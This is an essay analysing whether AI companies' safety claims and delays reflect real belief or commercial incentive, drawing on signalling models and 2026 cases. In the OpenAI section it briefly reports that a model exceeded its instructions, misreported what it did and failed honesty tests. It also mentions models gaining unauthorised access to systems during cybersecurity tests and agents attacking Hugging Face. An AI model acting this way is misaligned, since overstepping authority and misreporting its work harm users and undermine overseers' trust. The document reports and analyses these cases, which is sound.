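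Former insiders can speak more freely, but they often have a past decision to defend. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who were on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in 2023, testified at the trial to concerns about his truthfulness. They had seen him at work, which few critics have, but they also lost their seats when he returned. People who stay have interests too. Brockman told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, and someone with that much money at risk has a strong incentive to believe that the company is being careful. An anonymous survey of everyone who works on a company's risk tests would avoid much of this selection bias if outsiders ran it and the company could not block the results.

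## Checking reasons against costs, conduct and rivals

Outsiders can rarely read a company's emails or survey its staff, but they can sometimes see what it gave up for a stated reason. Economists have worked out when such a sacrifice is informative and how much people can learn from words alone.

### What costless words can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, it binds nobody and nobody can check it. In the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), one side knows a fact and sends a message, and the other side acts on that message, but the two sides prefer somewhat different actions. Talk can still be informative, but it gets vaguer as their interests diverge.

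Suppose a company knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, and the company wants them 0.1 less strict. If the regulator trusted exact figures, the company would understate each one by 0.1. The most it can credibly reveal is whether the danger is above or below 0.7. A company at exactly 0.7 would like a strictness of 0.6. If it reports "low", it gets 0.35, the middle of the lower range, and if it reports "high", it gets 0.85, the middle of the upper range. Both are 0.25 away from what it wants, so it gains nothing by lying. If the company wanted rules at least 0.25 less strict than the regulator did, the regulator could learn nothing from its reports.

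Honest companies may therefore have to give vague warnings, because nobody would believe precise ones. In this example, a warning is also more credible than a reassurance, because the company would like to play the danger down. AI companies may want to play the danger down or exaggerate it, since a warning can bring unwelcome rules but can also make a product look powerful.

### A delay that only a believer would accept

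Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer could identify able applicants when every applicant has a reason to claim ability. A university degree can indicate ability even if the course teaches nothing useful, provided that able people find it easier to complete. The degree works as a costly signal because less able people would not find it worth the effort.

A delayed release can work the same way. In this invented example, two companies consider a delay that would cost each $500 million in sales. Each would gain $300 million from looking cautious, through easier recruiting and friendlier regulators. They differ only in how likely they think an accident is if they release now.

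| | Believes the danger | Does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of an accident costing the company $4 billion | 10% | 1% |
| Expected loss that the delay avoids | $400 million | $40 million |
| Gain from looking cautious | $300 million | $300 million |
| Lost sales | $500 million | $500 million |
| Net result of delaying | +$200 million | −$160 million |

Only the believer would delay if the delay cost between $340 million and $700 million. At $200 million both companies would gain by delaying, and at $800 million neither would delay, so in either case an observer could not tell them apart. A believer that also cared about harm to other people would accept a higher cost.

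An observer therefore has to estimate the reputational gain as well as the cost. Even a convincing signal is evidence only of what the company believes, and the company may be wrong. But it is evidence against motivated belief, because financial incentives seldom lead people to beliefs that cost them money.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from huge amounts of text, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, attributed the delay mainly to security and alignment work. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's claim that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

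Outsiders can only roughly estimate the cost of a six-week delay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion for six weeks. The delay would cost only the extra sales the next model would have brought in. If that model would raise revenue by 10%, the delay would cost about $0.8 billion, or four days' revenue. At 30%, it would cost about $2.3 billion. Anthropic would lose more if customers moved to a rival and stayed there, and less if the extra time produced a better model.

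A shortage of computing power would make the delay cheaper, because chips not training a new model can serve paying customers. Anthropic acknowledged in its share prospectus that it had underestimated its computing needs (Madison Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). It mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for its operating loss (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). A company short of computing power could present a delay it needed anyway as voluntary.

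A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it normally would. Anyone with the original training schedule could answer this, but Anthropic has not published it. The company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, who may be able to see the schedule.

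Investors seemed to like the news. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading. If investors thought looking cautious was worth more than the delay would cost, a company that did not believe in the danger might also have delayed. But one morning's price is weak evidence. The essay also proposed new laws, and the shares may have been recovering after falling below their offering price the week before.

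In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model built by his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thought was slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. The estimate measures the benefit to the public, which can be far smaller than the loss to the company. But it also suggests that Anthropic lost little ground in the research race.

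Lifland expected more from a second step. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimated that if the company did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates used the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent.

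Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has offered to wait 14. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found that offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. The gap fits either a sincere company that fears losing to careless rivals if it waits alone or a company that wants credit for caution while giving up little. Anthropic calls its wait an experiment, which makes it easy to end.

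Amodei also announced that Anthropic would pause the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This is probably a stronger signal than the training delay, because withholding a finished model loses the company sales every day. Its strength depends on whether Anthropic has a model ready to sell.

Anthropic has accepted a clearer loss in its dispute with the Department of War. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei's reputation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company refused to allow the government all lawful uses of its models, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The department also labelled the company a national security risk, and Anthropic was still fighting the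 label in court in October. A company that only wanted to look principled would probably have settled by then. But the dispute is about how a customer may use a model, so it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would give up over biological weapons or loss of control.

### OpenAI's cancelled release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reported that the model also fell short in tests of honesty.

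OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers waited two months at most. The company already had an earlier Astra model, so it lost only the extra sales that GPT-6.1 would have brought. If GPT-6.1 would have raised sales by 5%, a six-week wait cost about two days' revenue. OpenAI may also have wasted some of what it spent training GPT-6.1, unless it used that work in GPT-6.2.

The model exceeded its instructions and then misreported what it did. These faults would have harmed OpenAI's own customers and discouraged them from paying for it, which makes the delay harder to read as a sacrifice. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, made a similar point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He found it peculiar that people debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should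 sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. A company that cared only about profit might have withheld the model too. OpenAI's handling of a model that served its customers well but endangered other people would be a better test of its sincerity.

Reputation may also have played a part. Beaumont noted that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI was also recovering from an incident that summer in which its AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. But OpenAI had already committed to more caution on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing that incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the highest danger level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. Because the September decision followed from a policy OpenAI had already explained, the stated reason is less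 likely to have been an improvised excuse. A computing shortage is also possible, but it fits poorly with the release of a successor so soon afterwards.

In the same collection of reactions, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily remove the underlying problem. GPT-6.2 might have passed because OpenAI fixed the fault, trained the model specifically to pass the test, or lowered the passing standard. Results for both models on tests that OpenAI had not used in training would help distinguish these possibilities.

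### What Anthropic told investors

False statements can also cost a company money where the law makes it liable for them. Under US securities law, a company that sells shares to the public is liable to investors for material misstatements and omissions in its registration statement, even those made in good faith. Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. Readers can compare it with its chief executive's public statements that autumn.

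In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models more slowly, and that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". Nolan recalls that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

The filing describes the same danger in more guarded language. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", inside the company and elsewhere, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz objected to the passive voice. He thought Anthropic was playing down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company.

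Anthropic also has a legal reason to write this way. Investors who lose money can sue over a risk the company left out, but they have little to gain by suing over a risk that never materialised. Companies therefore list every danger they can think of. Axios counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. A promise to sacrifice profit for safety, by contrast, adds legal risk, because investors could call it misleading if the company broke it. A sincere company with careful lawyers would therefore list many dangers and promise little.

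Anthropic did more than it had promised. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the company would do nothing on its own to slow down except admit embedded evaluators. About a month later, Anthropic announced the training delay and the 14-day wait.

Specific facts in the filing are better evidence than general warnings, because inventing them would be a misstatement. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It also wrote that its most capable models had shown abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons, and that people had already got around its safeguards. These disclosures support its public warnings, and they were awkward to make while it was trying to sell shares.

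The largest difference between the two audiences concerns AI that improves AI. Mowshowitz reads the filing as telling investors that Anthropic's plan depends on using its models to build better ones, and that it will lose to rivals if this fails. In his November essay, which Lifland quotes, Amodei wrote that letting models build their successors without human involvement would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. The positions are compatible, because he distinguishes this extreme from the more limited help that models already give. But as C. Wright Mills would have expected, investors heard mostly about the need to speed up and the public mostly about the need for a limit. The filing is also evidence that Anthropic's staff have a strong incentive for motivated belief, since they will have to decide where safe assistance ends while believing that the company's future depends on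 the answer.

Anthropic's leaders are better protected from investors than most executives are. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. One share, held by the founders' company, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Investors who dislike a costly delay can sell their shares, but they cannot easily replace the founders.

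### What Anthropic asked of Congress

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The table compares the leaked bill with the principles in Amodei's November essay, as quoted by Lifland and in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

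| Question | Anthropic's private bill, October | Amodei's public essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who may test models? | Evaluators without a licence | Government agencies, or organisations they license |
| When may the government block a model? | When it shows a court that a catastrophe is imminent | When the risk to the public is unacceptable, under a defined administrative process |
| May states pass stricter laws? | Not in some areas | Yes, in most areas |

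On all three questions, the private version would have been less burdensome for an AI company. But the essay came after the leak, so Anthropic may have changed its position by then. It had already said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. It may also have asked for what it thought Congress would pass. Amodei's earlier opposition to overriding state laws does not settle the matter, because the proposal he opposed in 2025 offered no federal rules in return.

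If Anthropic lobbies for the essay's terms in the next draft of the bill, its private and public positions will match, although criticism may be the reason. Either way, the bill is better evidence of how Anthropic wants to be regulated than of how dangerous it thinks AI is, because people who fear a catastrophe may still prefer a regulator that has to go to court before it can stop them.

### Different business models, similar evidence

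Comparing companies can help show whether a stated reason comes from evidence or from incentives. If companies that earn money in different ways study the same danger and give the same reason for the same decision, their business models are a poor explanation for that reason. If their reasons differ according to how they earn money, reframing or motivated belief becomes more likely. The comparison is imperfect because founders also choose business models that suit their beliefs. For example, someone who already fears open weights will tend to start a company that sells access to its models.

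Google DeepMind's parent company earns most of its money from advertising, and the laboratory's researchers long published freely. The Financial Times article *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* reported in April 2025 that the laboratory had made publication harder and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Current and former staff told the newspaper the aim was to protect Google's lead. One employee said the laboratory had stopped a paper that made Google's Gemini model look worse than a rival's.

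Google DeepMind came to publish less for what its staff described as competitive reasons, even though Demis Hassabis had privately warned about open-sourcing AI in 2016. Competition alone can therefore lead a company to publish less, a decision that OpenAI's charter explained by safety. OpenAI's reason may still be true, but its decision is weaker evidence for that reason than it would be if only companies worried about safety had chosen to publish less.

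Chinese developers have often published weights without making Meta's claim that openness makes AI safer. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage, and that openness earns respect and attracts talented people. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's success, he told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek how much openness can help a model spread, and the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models that June. Li gave a commercial reason for changing his position and did not claim to have learned anything new about risk.

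DeepSeek has acknowledged the danger that closed companies cite. In a 2025 Nature article about its R1 model, its researchers wrote that users could trick the model into producing dangerous content, and that further training could remove a public model's protections. DeepSeek had published the weights anyway. People can agree on the risks of open weights and still disagree about whether to release them, because they judge the harm differently or have different things to gain.

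However, Chinese and American companies have faced somewhat different evidence. Chinese models have usually been less capable than the best American ones, so publishing them may have added less risk. Chinese companies also answer to a different government and public, which may not expect them to give a safety reason.

AI researchers expect money and competition to strongly influence companies' decisions. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They asked whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. The others thought it would depend on the company or the government.

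| Reason | Interviews mentioning it |
|---|---|
| **For keeping the models internal** | |
| Protecting a competitive advantage | 12 |
| Limited computing power | 10 |
| Security, or stopping the capability from spreading | 6 |
| **For releasing them** | |
| Pressure from investors and the need for revenue | 10 |
| Government intervention | 7 |

Participants gave competition as a reason for secrecy twice as often as security, and the security category is itself partly commercial because it includes the fear of distillation by rivals. Their answers are predictions about a future kind of model, not accounts of past decisions, and only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. Still, the answers suggest that an observer has to work out which commercial pressure was stronger at the time before calling a decision convenient, since revenue pressure favours release and the fear of helping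 rivals favours secrecy.

### How imitation confuses the comparison

When companies give the same reason, some may be copying others rather than reaching it independently. On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei published his first essay on slowing AI development. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Nobody could have run new safety tests in a day. The three leaders may have already held the view and waited for someone else to go first, or they may have thought it unwise to be the one who disagreed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, had dissented two days earlier. Nvidia benefits from a fast race, so his dissent suited its business. But the others may also have had a commercial reason to agree, since a slowdown that bound everyone would spare each of them some of the cost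 of racing.

Staff expressed the same concern before the executives did. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control AI and that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Their statement makes it less likely that the executives were only imitating Amodei in September, although the signatories and executives work in the same small field and read much of the same research.

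### Two rivals and a weakness in cryptography

In a joint statement of 5 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI gave one reason for withholding similar discoveries. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithm and declined to publish their methods. They said they were also strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks.

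The separate discoveries support each other. The matching explanations add much less support, because the companies wrote them together and consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete to sell access to closed models, so their agreement does not show that the reason holds across different commercial interests.

Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Like the companies, the agency saw no immediate threat. American agencies were less clear about the severity. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) contrasts two notices from 2 December. Three agencies jointly found no immediate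 and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency (NSA), one of the three, separately described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

The British confirmation is strong evidence that the weaknesses exist. If the agency would confirm a real weakness 95% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, its confirmation favours a real weakness by 19 to 1. A company might withhold its methods to protect the public or to keep a valuable technique from competitors, and both motives require a real weakness. If companies with either motive always told the truth about their discoveries, confirmation would be equally likely for both and would not help distinguish them. Confirmation does make it less likely that a company invented the danger for publicity. If invention were common enough to lower the chance of confirmation to 70% among commercially motivated companies,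 confirmation would favour the motive of protecting the public by about 1.4 to 1.

Several motives remain plausible. Secrecy keeps a research method from rivals, and the discovery advertises the power of the unreleased models. Anthropic still had a reason to look useful to the US government. Outside pressure probably played a part too. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relayed a report that the NSA wanted a pause, with any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The argument may well be right, and it also supports work that both companies wanted to continue.

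The companies' conduct gives some support to their claims of danger. Both brought forward the replacement of their own vulnerable cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. The work is expensive and disruptive, and they would have little reason to hurry if they thought the weaknesses trivial. But it also protects their own models and secrets, so a purely self-interested company would do the same.

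Whether the companies later publish their methods will be better evidence of their motives. Once few important systems depend on the weak algorithms, publishing the methods would endanger hardly anyone and could help cryptographers test the replacements. If Anthropic and OpenAI still keep the methods secret then, competition or government pressure will explain the secrecy better than the danger the companies cited in December.
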